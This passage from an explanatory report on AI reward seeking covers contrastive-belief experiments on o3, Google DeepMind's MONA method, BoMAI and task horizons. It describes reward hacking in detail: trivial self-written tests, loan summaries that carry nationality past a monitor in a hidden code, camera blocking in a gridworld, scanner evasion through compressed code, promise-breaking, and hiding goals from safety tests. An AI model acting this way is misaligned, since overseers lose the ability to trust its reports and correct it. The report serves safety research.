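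- Reasoning about other episodes takes effort and brings no extra reward in this one.
- Rewards for other copies are available during training and hard to resist. A model that wanted to fill the universe with paperclips would know that training offers no chance to do so, and could wait.
- The model may lose its broader aim before it learns to protect it. If its horizon is short in calendar time, it won't even try, because the change would take effect too late to matter to it.

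Other considerations favor the model that protects its goal. An on-episode reward seeker already studies the process that oversees it, so it has much of the knowledge it would need to protect a goal. The goal-protecting model is also more likely to pass safety tests because it tries to, while an on-episode reward seeker may openly exploit a test and be sent back for more training. Developers who keep whichever model looks best could therefore select for concealment. An on-episode reward seeker's aim might also broaden after release, when most of the testing is over, for instance through notes that one copy leaves for the next.

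One tentative estimate from 2026 assumes that a model released in the near future pursues reward for its own sake, and divides the possibilities as follows:

| Type of reward seeker | Probability |
|---|---|
| On-episode | 55% |
| Beyond-episode, protects its goal from training | 25% |
| Beyond-episode, does not protect its goal | 20% |

The estimate favors on-episode seekers mainly because near-future models probably won't be good at protecting their goals, their sense of self seems easy to change, and training will probably include some interaction between episodes. These reasons are plausible, but two of them could change. More capable models should be better at protecting their goals, and developers choose how much their episodes interact. Even if the estimate is right, training on short episodes has only slightly better than even odds of producing an agent that cares only about the episode,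 as BoMAI does by definition.

### What experiments on reward seeking have measured

A reward seeker and a well-intentioned model act alike when the grader rewards what the developers want, so it is hard to tell them apart from ordinary behavior. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model believes about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. In one set, the grader prefers one way of writing code and users prefer another. The other set reverses these preferences. If each copy then follows its supposed grader, the difference in their behavior measures how strongly the model seeks reward.

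Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training, taken from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users or developers. Behavior changed comparatively little when the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities, so the models hadn't simply become more responsive to authority.

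In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then couldn't finish its task without the tool. The documents claimed either that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
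|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's rate stayed near its original level when it believed that the grader rewards finishing, and fell to 9% when it believed the opposite. This suggests that the late version already acted as though finishing earned the reward. Both sets of documents lowered the early version's rate well below its starting level, probably because they contain so much about honesty. The difference between the columns is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

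The researchers also tested the method on models whose aims they already knew. According to the team's own summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), they trained three copies of an open model, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each copy was trained to please. On one coding-style test, a version of the same open model that Redwood Research had trained to exploit its rewards had a gap of 86 points in the grader's favor, compared with 33 for the original.

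The o3 result may not extend to every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks, and did not find the effect. This was one person's project for a training course, on a different model with a different training history, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it is evidence against assuming that any reinforcement learning of this kind produces reward seekers.

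Højmark and colleagues deliberately define reward seeking broadly, to include both a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake and one that wants approval so it can avoid modification and pursue some other aim later. In the promise test, both would break the promise if they thought the grader rewarded doing so. On-episode and beyond-episode seekers would also both break it, because the test doesn't make them choose between this episode's reward and another's. To tell these two apart, researchers could adapt the method so that the documents describe an action that lowers the current episode's reward but raises the reward of other copies. An on-episode seeker would avoid that action, and a beyond-episode seeker would take it unless it was protecting its goal from modification.

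## Can short-sighted optimization prevent reward tampering in trained models?

Training on short episodes doesn't guarantee that a model will optimize only for outcomes within the episode, but developers can at least keep training from rewarding an action for what it leads to later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proposed a way to do this called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). It trains a model to choose each action for its immediate reward, which includes an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later.

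### One-step rewards with an overseer's foresight

MONA targets reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want if they understood it. Reward intervention is one example, and exploiting a loophole in a scoring rule is another. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two kinds:

- In single-step reward hacking, a policy takes an undesired action and receives a high reward for it.
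- In multi-step reward hacking, a policy follows an undesired strategy over several steps and receives a high total reward. At least two of the steps are jointly necessary for that total, but neither is sufficient by itself.

Some reward hacks take a single step, such as a chatbot flattering a user for a good rating, while others take two or more, such as an agent disabling a sensor and then exploiting the blind spot.

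Multi-step hacking can be much harder to detect, because early steps can undermine the evaluation of later ones or lead to situations nobody has seen before. When AlphaGo played Move 37 against Lee Sedol, top players at first thought it was a blunder, but the outcome under the rules of Go eventually showed that it was brilliant. If the reward is imperfect, an overseer may never find out whether a baffling strategy was brilliant or a cheat.

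Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA differ in what they maximize when the agent chooses its action at step i of a T-step episode:

| Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|
| Expected value of r_i + γr_{i+1} + γ²r_{i+2} + … + γ^(T−i) r_T | r_i^I + r_i^A |

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much weight later rewards get. In MONA's objective, r_i^I is the immediate reward from the task, and r_i^A is the non-myopic approval, which the overseer sets by estimating how much the action improves the agent's prospects, without waiting to see the outcome.

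An agent can therefore still learn to make long-term plans. In a blog post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah contrast the method with ordinary training, in which the optimizer discovers which early actions lead to later rewards, whether or not a person understands why. In MONA, all the foresight comes from the reward, so training favors only the plans that make sense to the overseer.

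To apply this to a neural network, developers record an episode as usual, cut it into one-step episodes, and add the approval to each step's reward. They can then use a standard training algorithm.

MONA differs from BoMAI in several ways:

| | BoMAI | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | A planner whose code specifies its goal | A neural network whose goals depend on training |
| Horizon | One episode | One step |
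| Barrier | A sealed room | None |
| Source of foresight | The agent's own world-model | The overseer's forecast |

BoMAI needs a sealed room because its episode lasts long enough for outside events to affect a reward. MONA meets the same timing condition by having the overseer set each reward before the action's later effects can influence it. The other two conditions still apply. If developers later revise the approvals based on results, or choose between trained models by their long-term effects, they bring back the pressure that MONA was meant to remove.

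### What the theorem rules out

Farquhar and colleagues state MONA's advantage in terms of control incentives, which an agent has on anything it could influence to gain reward. In their Theorem 3.1, s_i is the state that action a_i leads to:

- An ordinary agent choosing a_i has a control incentive on every state and reward from then on: s_i, …, s_T and r_i, …, r_T.
- A MONA agent has one on s_i, r_i^I and r_i^A, but not on any later state or reward.

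The proof traces paths in a causal influence diagram. For an ordinary agent, a path runs from the action a_i through the states s_i, s_{i+1} and so on to every later reward. A MONA agent's action also affects later states, but no path through those states reaches a reward that counts toward the agent's objective at step i.

This requires that no arrow run from a later state back to r_i^A. Short-sighted optimization can't ensure that by itself, because the overseer decides what information goes into the approval. The theorem also doesn't remove the agent's incentive to influence r_i^A directly, for example by making a useless action sound promising. BoMAI has the same kind of incentive to influence its operator.

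A second result resembles BoMAI's Theorem 4. If the overseer's approval exactly forecasts how much reward a human expert would collect from the next state onward, a perfectly optimized MONA agent earns at least as much as the expert. It can earn more because at each step it picks the action that leaves the expert in the best position, even if the expert wouldn't have thought of it. Unlike BoMAI's theorem, this one doesn't need an endless series of episodes, but it assumes perfect optimization and a perfect forecast.

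### Easy tests for easy code

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on two language-model tasks and a gridworld. In the language-model tasks, both methods got the same feedback at each step. The only difference was whether training also credited earlier actions with later rewards.

In the first task, Gemini 1.5 Flash reads a programming problem, writes ten tests for a solution, and then writes code to pass them. Another copy of the model scores the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they cover. The reward for the code is the fraction of the model's own tests that the code passes, minus 0.002 per character. The test score counts a tenth as much as the reward for the code.

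Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They trained it on 649 problems, kept another 500 for evaluation, and ran each method with ten random seeds.

Ordinary reinforcement learning achieved the higher measured reward but did worse on high-quality tests that the model never saw. After about 500 training steps, the model typically wrote one trivial test ten times. For a list-sorting problem, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and its code returned the input unchanged. Writing "return A" instead of "return sorted(A)" saves eight characters, worth 0.016 in reward. Later in training, the model switched to code that returned a constant.

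The model trained with MONA wrote "sorted(A)" and kept improving on the hidden tests. MONA does not reward test-writing for making the code easier to write, so the model had no incentive to write trivial tests.

The model also had no reason to write thorough tests, because ten copies of a trivial test can score as well as ten varied tests. It probably kept writing varied tests because it already did so before training. MONA removed the incentive to write bad tests, but a model that started out writing trivial ones might well have continued.

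### Loan decisions and a monitor

The second task asks Gemini 1.5 Flash to review invented loan applications without considering nationality. The model first writes a summary that should leave nationality out, then accepts or rejects the application from the summary alone. A monitor reads the summary and gives a penalty of up to 1 for references to nationality. The decision earns a reward of +1 if it matches the label in the data and −1 otherwise.

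The researchers deliberately biased the data so that nationality always predicts the label, while an applicant's cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. A model that ignores nationality can therefore average a reward of at most 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4, compared with 1 for a model that uses it.

Over five random seeds, ordinary reinforcement learning produced models that scored far above 0.4, although the average monitor penalty was below 0.002. Their summaries carried information about nationality in a form that the monitor did not detect. To confirm this, the researchers changed only the stated nationality in each application, and these models' scores fell sharply. MONA models scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect their scores.

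The experiment shows that a monitor can miss this kind of encoding, but not that the monitor's penalties taught the models to hide their reasoning. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so it rewarded references to nationality, and the results were much the same. They think that Gemini already tended to avoid mentioning nationality, so the model learned a hidden way to use that information before an open one.

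The researchers also checked whether the hack required two coordinated steps. They gave the trained models' summaries to an untrained copy of Gemini and let it decide. Early in training, this copy did about as well as the trained model, so the summaries alone accounted for most of the performance. Later, the trained model did much better than the copy, which suggests that it had learned to write and read a private code in the summaries.

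### A blocked camera

The third experiment models sensor tampering on a 4 × 4 grid containing an agent, two boxes and a hole. The designers want the agent to push one box into the hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera with one box, push the other into the hole undetected, and then push the first one in too.

The agent receives +1 for each box and −0.01 for each step, for up to 50 steps. The intended reward, which it never sees, is +1 for the first box and −1 for any further box, with the same cost per step. If the honest route takes 8 steps and the cheating route takes 20, the returns are:

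| Route | Return the agent receives | Intended return |
|---|---|---|
| One box, camera clear | 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Two boxes, camera blocked | 2 − 0.20 = 1.80 | 1 − 1 − 0.20 = −0.20 |

Fifty steps reduce the reward by only 0.50, so whatever route the agent takes, cheating brings at least 1.50, while delivering one box brings less than 1. An ordinary agent that finds a way to block the camera and deliver both boxes in time will therefore prefer to cheat.

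For MONA, the researchers calculated the best policy under the intended reward. An action's approval is the reward this policy would earn from the next position. A first step along the honest route leaves 7 steps to go, so its approval is 0.93, or 0.92 after the 0.01 step penalty. A first step toward the camera might leave the best policy 9 steps from the goal, so its approval would be 0.91, or 0.90 after the penalty. The agent takes the honest step because the comparison excludes the 1.80 it could eventually collect by cheating.

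*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the reference data that the original team released for neural-network agents. With ordinary reinforcement learning, agents hacked the reward in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the rates were 0.0% and 99.9%.

MONA might have worked only by keeping the agents from discovering the trick. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by starting training from a policy that always blocked the camera. MONA removed the behavior and taught the agent to deliver one box, in about as many steps as learning from scratch. In this task the approval rewarded the intended behavior, whereas the test score in the programming task gave no advantage to either varied or repetitive tests.

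### Noisy approval and longer horizons

Real overseers make mistakes, so the researchers added random noise to the approval in the gridworld. One-step agents became less reliable as the noise increased. The example above shows why. The better first step is worth only 0.02 more than the worse one, so an error of 0.03 can reverse the choice.

In this version, the agent maximizes the task rewards over the next few steps plus an approval score for the position it would reach. A longer horizon helps because the actual rewards can outweigh the noise in the approval. Even with very noisy approval, some horizon gave good performance without hacking, but extending it further made the agents start blocking the camera.

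Agents with no approval needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but they hacked less than agents with very noisy approval. Approval based on poor foresight can therefore be worse than no approval, because the noise may happen to reward a step toward the camera.

In another variant, the agent had to place one, two or three translucent boxes to block the view. When the hack required more boxes, agents could be trained with a longer horizon without learning it. This matches the earlier arithmetic, in which a short horizon protects against tampering that takes a long time to prepare. But designers of a real system won't know how many steps the quickest hack takes.

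A longer horizon doesn't always bring more reward. Suppose one path brings rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and another brings −1, 10 and −100. A one-step agent takes the first path and ends up with a total of 91. A two-step agent compares totals of −9 and 9 over the first two steps, takes the second path and ends up with −91. This makes it difficult to prove that a particular horizon rules out a class of hacks.

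### Why hacking returns when approval depends on outcomes

An overseer might reasonably want to check what an action leads to before approving it. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task by giving each summary to a copy of Gemini that they had stopped training. That copy made the loan decision, and they used the decision's score as the approval for the summary.

Training was still myopic, but the hack returned. The model learned to write summaries that led the other copy to take nationality into account. Although it no longer had an incentive to coordinate with its future self, it could coordinate with the copy that replaced that future self. This kind of approval adds the missing arrow to the diagram, from a later event back to r_i^A, so the theorem no longer applies.

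Approval can depend on outcomes to different degrees. The paper ranks six methods roughly from safest to least safe:

| Basis for approval | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Forecast of how the overseer would finish the task | Limits the agent to plans the overseer could carry out |
| Forecast of how useful the action is if the agent continues | The action only has to look useful |
| Forecast by a more capable predictor | The predictor may foresee a hack and count it as success |
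| Result when the overseer finishes the task in a simulator | The agent can steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| Result when the AI finishes the task in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator pays |
| Actual result in the real world | Equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning |

With the third method, a better forecast can be less safe. Traders in a prediction market might notice that a loan summary secretly conveys nationality, predict that the decision will score well, and bid up the price. The overseer would see only the high price and would reward the hack without understanding it. A less accurate overseer who rewarded only what they understood might have rated the summary lower.

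The rule against observing outcomes can have exceptions. In the comments on the blog post, Shah recommended letting the overseer of a computer-using agent see the immediate result of each action, because this seems safe and prevents many silly errors. For example, if the overseer mistakenly approves a click on a restaurant's menu when the agent should be booking a table, they can approve going back at the next step.

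### Hacks that remain

MONA does not address single-step hacking. In the programming task, some models wrote code that listed the expected answer to each test instead of solving the problem. The penalty for long code removed the incentive to do this, but it worked only against that particular exploit. The earlier evidence that models trained on ratings can learn to exploit their judges applies to MONA too.

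The gridworld has the same gap. If a MONA agent is placed beside the second box when the camera is already blocked and the first box is in the hole, it will push the second box in because the extra point arrives immediately. MONA removes only the incentive to create that situation.

The protection therefore depends on what counts as a step. An agent can't do much with a single click before the overseer evaluates it, but a step that covers a day's work with internet access may leave room for a complete tampering scheme. Farquhar and colleagues say a step should be too small, by a safe margin, for the agent to do unacceptable damage, but they acknowledge that nobody knows how small that is for a strongly superhuman agent.

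Optimizing over short steps doesn't guarantee how the policy will behave. An agent might hack its reward by chance if every step toward the hack happens to earn the most approval. Or it might have goals that differ from its reward and act now to commit its future selves to those goals. Reinforcement learning under MONA wouldn't specifically encourage this second behavior, but it could still select a model that thinks this way because the model does well in other respects.

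The experiments don't measure how likely this is. They use small tasks designed to elicit a particular hack, and each language-model episode has only two steps. In early versions of the programming task, the model rarely tried to cheat, so ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA both produced safe behavior.

MONA made no difference in another task. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried to coordinate, but they always went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. The researchers suspect a problem with the training setup. MONA has clear advantages where ordinary training learns a multi-step hack, but these experiments can't show how often that happens in practice.

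### Does approval carry the same dangers?

In their post, Farquhar and colleagues trace the concern about an agent's unrewarded goals largely to Richard Ngo's 2020 essay *Arguments Against Myopic Training*. Ngo argued more broadly that approval feedback is harder to provide than ordinary reward and has no clear safety benefit.

One of Ngo's arguments uses the optimal Q-function, Q*(s, a), which is the total reward an agent would get by taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterward. If a supervisor gives Q* as immediate approval, a one-step agent will choose the same actions as a long-term planner. In the gridworld, a supervisor who accurately forecast the reward the agent would actually receive would value the first step toward blocking the camera at 1.80. If turning back after an honest first step took two extra moves, the supervisor would value the honest step at 1.78, because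 the agent could still go on to cheat. An agent trained with MONA would therefore block the camera.

The conversion also works in reverse. For any approval function M(s, a), an ordinary agent behaves optimally in the same way if its reward is

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ × max M(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Take the earlier MONA example, where the forecast assumed the intended policy, and let γ = 1. The honest first step was worth 0.92 in all, and the best next step is worth 0.93. The equivalent reward is 0.92 − 0.93 = −0.01, which is just the cost of moving.

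Ngo concluded that myopic and non-myopic training can reward the same long-term reasoning. An agent that has to predict Q* will probably need to think about distant consequences, even if its reward arrives immediately. Shah agreed that myopic training needn't produce myopic reasoning in a reply to Ngo's essay, years before the MONA paper.

Despite this equivalence, approval and reward can still differ in how dangerous they are in practice, because people may make different mistakes when they provide them. Shah argued that a small error in a reward function can make a catastrophic plan optimal, whereas a small error in approval probably won't. One well-known agent learned to drive a racing boat in circles because its score rewarded this more than finishing the race. A person judging each action wouldn't have approved of the circling.

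Ngo replied with the example of an agent that collects berries. If the supervisor approves of whatever will bring in more berries, the agent will learn to acquire power, because power helps it collect them. Shah answered that the supervisor would disapprove when they saw the agent trying to take over the world. Ngo thought a supervisor who noticed this could just as well give the agent a low reward.

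MONA's experiments give Shah's side some support. In the language-model tasks, both methods received the same imperfect feedback, but only ordinary training led the model to learn the hack. MONA avoided it without the overseer having to notice the hack. However, the overseer only gave simple ratings of tests and summaries, so the experiments don't show what happens when an overseer must forecast the results of a complicated plan.

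Ngo's argument about manipulation applies to that situation. Suppose an agent writes novels one paragraph at a time, and a supervisor must decide how much the first paragraph will contribute to a bestseller. To judge this well, the supervisor predicts the remaining paragraphs, which contain propaganda in favor of AI. Reading the prediction makes the supervisor more favorable to AI, so they give the first paragraph a higher score, and the agent's plan has manipulated them before the agent has written any of the propaganda.

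A supervisor who can't predict the novel in that much detail is safe from its propaganda. But Ngo argued that such a supervisor also couldn't train an agent to do complicated work. To reward an agent for making a particular bolt, the supervisor might have to foresee where that bolt will go in a rocket months later. Ngo doubted that a supervisor could predict the rocket in enough detail to train the agent without also being able to predict the novel in enough detail to be exposed to its propaganda.

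This is a serious problem for an overseer who has to evaluate every detail in advance, but some useful approvals don't require such a forecast. An engineer can approve a bolt because it meets a specification, without imagining the finished rocket. Evan Hubinger pointed out that a supervisor could reward an agent for matching what the supervisor would have done. The supervisor then never has to predict the consequences of the agent's own plan. Ngo agreed that imitation was an exception but didn't expect it to be competitive with other methods.

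By the end, Ngo and Shah agreed on where they differed. Shah thought people could judge many actions without working out their consequences, and that an overseer assisted by AI might remain more capable than the agent. Ngo doubted that this would be enough for agents with new strategies.

Ngo also discussed waiting until the end of an episode and then giving approval for each earlier action. This makes the actions easier to judge but exposes the supervisor to more manipulation. A closely related failure later occurred in the loan experiment with outcome-based approval.

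Ngo's argument about tampering is harder to test. Ngo argues that an agent is unlikely to stumble on a way to alter its training code, so one that does alter it probably already wanted to. The important task is then to prevent that desire, and myopic training may do little to help. Agents in the gridworld did discover sensor tampering by exploring, but a 4 × 4 grid leaves very little to explore. The language-model experiments are closer to real training, but the models in them found ways to corrupt an evaluation that was part of their task, which is easier than breaking into the training system. MONA's evidence is strongest for this easier kind of hack.

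### Learned approval and later work

The researchers calculated the gridworld's approval function from the correct solution, which nobody would have for a difficult real task. Heath therefore tried learning the approval function from examples. One classifier estimates the probability that an action is part of intended behavior, and another the probability that it is part of a hack. The approval is the first probability minus the second.

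The best agent with learned approval never hacked its reward, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time:

| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best pilot run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from the original team's released data, so they don't independently replicate the neural-network result. Heath did rerun the simpler version of the gridworld that doesn't use a neural network.

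The last row provides little evidence about safety. The agent trained for 1,536 steps, enough for about 30 full-length episodes, compared with roughly a million steps in the original experiment. Its average return under the intended reward was −0.363. An agent that wanders until time runs out gets −0.50, so this one was mostly failing to deliver any box. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. More training might make the agent competent or teach it to exploit mistakes in the classifiers. Most of the pilot runs also used only one random seed.

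*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) revisits a set of gridworld safety problems with language-model agents and reports that reinforcement learning does not correct their failures. It concludes that standard changes to exploration and to how training assigns credit may not be enough. MONA changes how training assigns credit but also relies on an overseer's approval, so this conclusion applies to it only in part.

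MONA doesn't seem to have been used in production. Farquhar and colleagues advise against using it for current systems and recommend better monitoring first. In the comments on their post, one of them said most of the core team had moved on to other work and hoped others would test MONA on more realistic tasks.

RLHF on separate chatbot replies is the closest common practice, since it also optimizes one response at a time for a judge's approval. Cursor's continual training of Composer is far less similar, because its rewards depend on observed outcomes.

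## What does a short horizon cost, and would developers accept the cost?

A short horizon makes an agent less useful for work whose benefits take a long time to appear. Developers who accept that loss have to compete with developers who don't.

### What a myopic agent gives up

Suppose a company asks an agent to choose between two new features. The first will bring in $5,000 this week and nothing afterward, while the second will bring in nothing this week but $100,000 over the next year. An agent whose reward is this week's sales chooses the first, and the company earns $95,000 less than it could have.

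MONA, which uses an overseer's forecast as immediate reward, can avoid much of this loss. If the overseer expects the second feature to earn $40,000, the agent builds it, even though the forecast is far too low. But if nobody can see why the second feature would sell and the overseer expects it to earn $3,000, the agent builds the first. An agent trained with MONA therefore misses good strategies that its overseers can't recognize in advance.

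Farquhar and colleagues think it would be difficult or even impossible to get AlphaGo's Move 37 from an agent trained with MONA, because the foresight behind the move surprised people. In Go, this limit would only make the agent play worse, but where the score is imperfect, it also prevents baffling plans that exploit the score's flaws. Our evidence that agents' actions are beneficial gets weaker the more we want them to find brilliant plans that nobody understands.

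Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems. They think these systems can do only limited harm, and that developers can probably still detect and correct reward hacking before it becomes catastrophic. They expect this to change, and give the example of an agent trained to make money with a computer. The agent discovers that it can send phishing emails containing ransomware. Nobody anticipated this, but a basic scanner of outgoing code catches it. If the developers then penalize the agent in ordinary training for setting off the scanner, it might learn to compress the malicious code until the scanner misses it. An agent trained with MONA has no reason to learn this, because compressing the code doesn't make an action look more useful to the overseer.

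They compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which breeds resistant bacteria. Developers might therefore need MONA early for a safety property where even rare hidden failures are unacceptable. The general advice dates from 2025, and the reason for it weakens as models become able to do more harm.

### Is BoMAI competitive?

BoMAI's sealed room is another disadvantage. In a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen said that people could build such an agent but that it couldn't interact with the economy at high frequency. It couldn't run a website, for example, because a website has to respond to visitors within seconds and BoMAI's advice reaches the world only after the operator leaves the room.

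Christiano had also objected, in the comments on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, that BoMAI does too little for the computation it uses. Cohen replied that a tractable planner could replace its exhaustive search. He thought a practical version could be very competitive, because BoMAI is basically an ordinary reinforcement learner apart from its unusual prior. Christiano accepted this as a starting point, but would have preferred an explicit assumption about what a realistic planner can do, followed by an algorithm that uses such a planner.

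Christiano also wanted safety and competitiveness analyzed under the same conditions. If an agent becomes safe only once it is too expensive to be practical, we can learn little from a proof about the limit about any agent that people would use. Cohen agreed, but didn't think BoMAI's safety depended on the expense. He had only informal arguments for this, because the theorem doesn't cover the earlier stage, when BoMAI is cheaper to run.

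Christiano thought the main problem was that BoMAI gives answers that look good to a person. A better planner wouldn't help with that. He expected anyone who relied on these answers to fall behind people whose AI advisers had fewer restrictions.

Suppose two companies use AI to design drugs. One uses BoMAI, whose operator has to reward each proposal before a laboratory tests it. The other trains its agent on the laboratory's results, which directly rewards it for proposing drugs that work. After 100 tests, BoMAI may have just as much information about which drugs work, if its operator gives it the results, but it has an incentive to propose them only when the operator can recognize that they work. Its proposals can therefore improve only as fast as the operator's judgment does.

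### Can people supply the long view?

A short horizon would be less of a disadvantage if people could make the long-term decisions themselves and leave the rest to the AI. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers competing against a firm run entirely by AI. They doubt the all-AI firm would have much of an advantage.

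Barak and Edelman call a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits, as they can with a bridge design or a piece of software. A ten-year company strategy is long-term, because nobody can assess it with confidence until the firm has carried it out. They argue that AI with long-term goals could take control from people only if it were far more useful than short-term AI in several key fields. Otherwise, people using short-term AI could compete with it.

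Their first reason for doubting this is that the distant future is hard for anyone to predict. Weather models are far more accurate than simple rules of thumb over a few days, but the advantage disappears over longer periods. If business and politics are similarly chaotic, extra intelligence helps an engineer more than it helps a chief executive.

As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite cognitive scores from Swedish army entrance tests. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean and doctors about 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much. Christiano thought this was the weakest part of the essay, because firms don't select their leaders perfectly and the job requires experience and abilities that the tests don't measure. He took the executives' high pay as a sign that their abilities matter a good deal.

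Barak and Edelman's second reason is that reinforcement learning gets harder as the horizon grows. If every step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, an agent gets through 100 steps 37% of the time, but 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts. Developers will therefore train many powerful systems on short-term objectives, and Barak and Edelman expect those systems to pursue those objectives. For example, a language model could make a few bad predictions at the start by printing "blah" over and over, which would make its later words easy to predict. GPT-3 didn't do this because its training rewarded each prediction separately. In a footnote, they concede that training on short episodes might accidentally produce long-term goals, but they think preventing this would be easier than aligning an AI built to have such goals.

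Even if all of this is right, it doesn't show that developers would accept a horizon short enough to prevent tampering. Barak and Edelman would count a week-long programming project as short-term, because people can test the software at the end. But an agent with internet access would have plenty of time in a week to interfere with its reward.

### How gamed measures could lengthen horizons

Christiano agreed that AI would probably have its greatest advantage in short, well-defined tasks. But in a reply to the essay, he argued that developers who don't want an AI strategist might still create long-horizon AI by trying to stop short-horizon AI from cheating.

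Developers who want an AI to write good code can read the code and the AI's explanation, which is close to what MONA's overseer does, or they can run the code and see what users report in the first hour. Running it is usually much more informative, especially when the AI writes code that its developers struggle to follow. But judging code by these results also rewards code that hides problems, fakes user reports or tampers with the logs.

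Suppose an online shop trains an agent to maintain its website, using a score between 0 and 1 that depends on complaints, repeat customers and profits. The table shows what four courses of action would score at different times:

| Agent's behavior | Score after a day | Score after a month | Score after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the site honestly | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Hides the complaint form | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
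| Fakes records of repeat customers | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Gains control of the data that auditors use | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

The owners start by rewarding the agent for its score after a day, so it learns to hide the complaint form. A few weeks later, they notice that customers aren't coming back, and they start rewarding the score after a month instead. Hiding the form is now a bad choice, but the agent gets more reward from faking the records than from honest work. The annual audit exposes the fake records, so the owners switch to the score after a year. The agent then gets the most reward by controlling the audit, and the owners may have no later check that would reveal this.

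Each change also gives the agent more time to prepare. In the earlier arithmetic, tampering benefits the agent if preparation takes less than a fifth of the horizon. That is just under 5 hours for a one-day horizon, 6 days for a month and 73 days for a year.

Developers can also lengthen the horizon by accident. Christiano imagined a population of AI systems in which 95% have short-term goals and 5% have long-term goals. The 95% tamper whenever it brings an immediate benefit, and developers select against them when they discover the tampering. The 5% survive because they expect developers to find out and so hold back. Developers are left with systems that avoid only the tampering that someone would later notice.

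Christiano made a "wild guess" of 40% that tampering would become a significant problem soon enough to matter if developers kept using roughly the same techniques. One objection was that businesses would have good reason to solve the problem, because a dishonest AI would hurt the firm using it much as a dishonest employee would, whereas climate change is hard to stop because polluters don't bear most of the harm they cause. Christiano expected firms to adopt an easy technical solution if one existed. If none did, he expected competition to favor the firms that kept training away whatever problems they could see.

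Cursor's developers stopped Composer from deliberately making broken tool calls, and they didn't have to reward later outcomes to do it. This gives the optimists some support, but the exploit was easy to see in the training data. Christiano's argument is about tampering that leaves no trace until weeks or months later, which a developer can't penalize without looking that far ahead.

### Longer tasks in 2026

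Customers want AI to complete longer tasks, which gives developers another, much simpler reason to lengthen horizons. The best-known measure of how long a task AI can complete comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve that predicts each model's chance of success from that time. A model's "time horizon" is usually the task length at which that chance is 50%.

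METR measures how long a task would take a person, which differs from an agent's horizon. A model might finish a week of human work in a few hours. It could also complete a long task after training that rewarded only one step at a time, if an overseer approved each step.

METR's time horizon estimates have risen quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports a time horizon of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The second estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete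 tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

There are two reasons not to take these numbers too literally. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Real work is also messier than a benchmark. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's benchmark with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's.

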